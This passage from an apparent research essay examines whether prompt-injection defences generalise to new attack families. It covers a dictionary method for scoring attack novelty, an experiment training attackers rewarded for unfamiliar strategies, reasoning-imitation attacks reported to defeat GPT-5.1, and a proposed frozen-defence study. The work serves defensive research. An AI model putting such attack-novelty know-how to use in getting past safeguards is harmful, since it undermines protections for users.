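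He and colleagues adapted this method to prompt injection. A language model first describes the strategy behind each attack, and another model turns the description into a list of numbers, $x$. A dictionary $V$ contains the lists for a set of basic strategies learned from earlier attacks. To explain a new attack, the method looks for weights $z$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-Vz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

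The first term is small when the weighted sum of the basic strategies is close to the new one. The second term penalizes large weights, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so the method tends to use only a few strategies. A language model then reads the descriptions of the chosen strategies and scores how much of the new attack they explain.

He and colleagues used these scores to compare two ways of training an attacker. One attacker received a reward only for success, and the other received an extra reward for strategies that the dictionary explained poorly. After each phase, they trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on ChatInject, a family of attacks absent from both attackers' training data.

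| Attacker's reward | How well known strategies explain its attacks, first and last phase | Success rate of the unseen family, first and last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.80, 0.86 | 20%, 25% |
| Success and unfamiliar strategies | 0.78, 0.66 | 50%, 20% |

More unfamiliar training attacks went with better protection over time, as expected from Dabas and colleagues' results. But the second attacker's first defender was much worse, for unclear reasons, and the last two defenders were only five points apart. The experiment supports varied training but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

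It is also hard to decide what counts as the same skill. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning could be described as a new form of impersonation, which attackers have used from the start, yet GPT-5.1 resisted almost none of them. Go programs similarly struggled with variants of the cyclic attack, although people can beat all the variants in the same way. An attack that a person sees as a recombination of old skills can therefore still be new to the defender.

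Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

Even if Dabas and colleagues are right that most attacks are built from shared parts, developers still need defenders that learn those parts well enough to resist new combinations. The training comparison that Damianakis and Psounis cite suggests that defenders can do this to some extent for jailbreaks. But jailbreaks from published papers may be easier to resist than attacks adapted to the defence.

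### Freezing a defence until new attacks appear

Researchers could test both ideas by freezing a defence and waiting for people to discover new attack families. On a fixed date, they would save the whole system, including any filters, along with a version of the model without adversarial training. They would also save a dictionary of the attack strategies known by that date. Updating the saved system would spoil the experiment, because developers might train it on the new families.

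Over the next year or two, the researchers would collect families that first appeared after the date. People who had not seen any test results would judge how well the saved dictionary explained each family. Attackers would then adapt each family to the frozen system, all with the same budget. The possible outcomes could look like this, with hypothetical attack success rates:

| What the defence has learned | Known families | Later families the dictionary explains well | Later families it explains poorly |
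|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacks it trained on | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| The skills behind those attacks | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| Something more general, such as checking actions against the user's request | 5% | 8% | 10% |

The number of families in each column also matters. If the dictionary explained 19 of 20 later families, true novelty would be rare, and a defence that had learned the known skills would be safe from most new attacks. If it explained only half, training on known skills would leave the defence exposed to many new attacks.

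Two checks would make the results easier to trust. The first is to have the judges also score unusual but harmless text, because a dictionary with broad enough entries can explain anything. If that text scored as high as the new attacks, the scores would mean little. The second is to run each new family of attacks on the version of the model without adversarial training. This would show whether the attacks are effective, since a weak attack fails against almost any model.

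The sample size would be the number of attack families, however many prompts each contained. If 12 later families all failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such families that would succeed would still be 22%. A single laboratory might wait years for enough families, so several laboratories would probably have to pool their discoveries.

GPT-5.1 went through a rough version of this experiment. OpenAI trained it before anyone had described the attacks that imitate reasoning, and it failed against nearly all of them. This doesn't show how often a new family of attacks would succeed, because it is only one family and it drew attention because it worked so well. OpenAI could run a fairer test by keeping an unchanged copy of GPT-5.6 and recording every family that people, or attackers unrelated to GPT-Red, discover after July 2026, including the families that fail against it.
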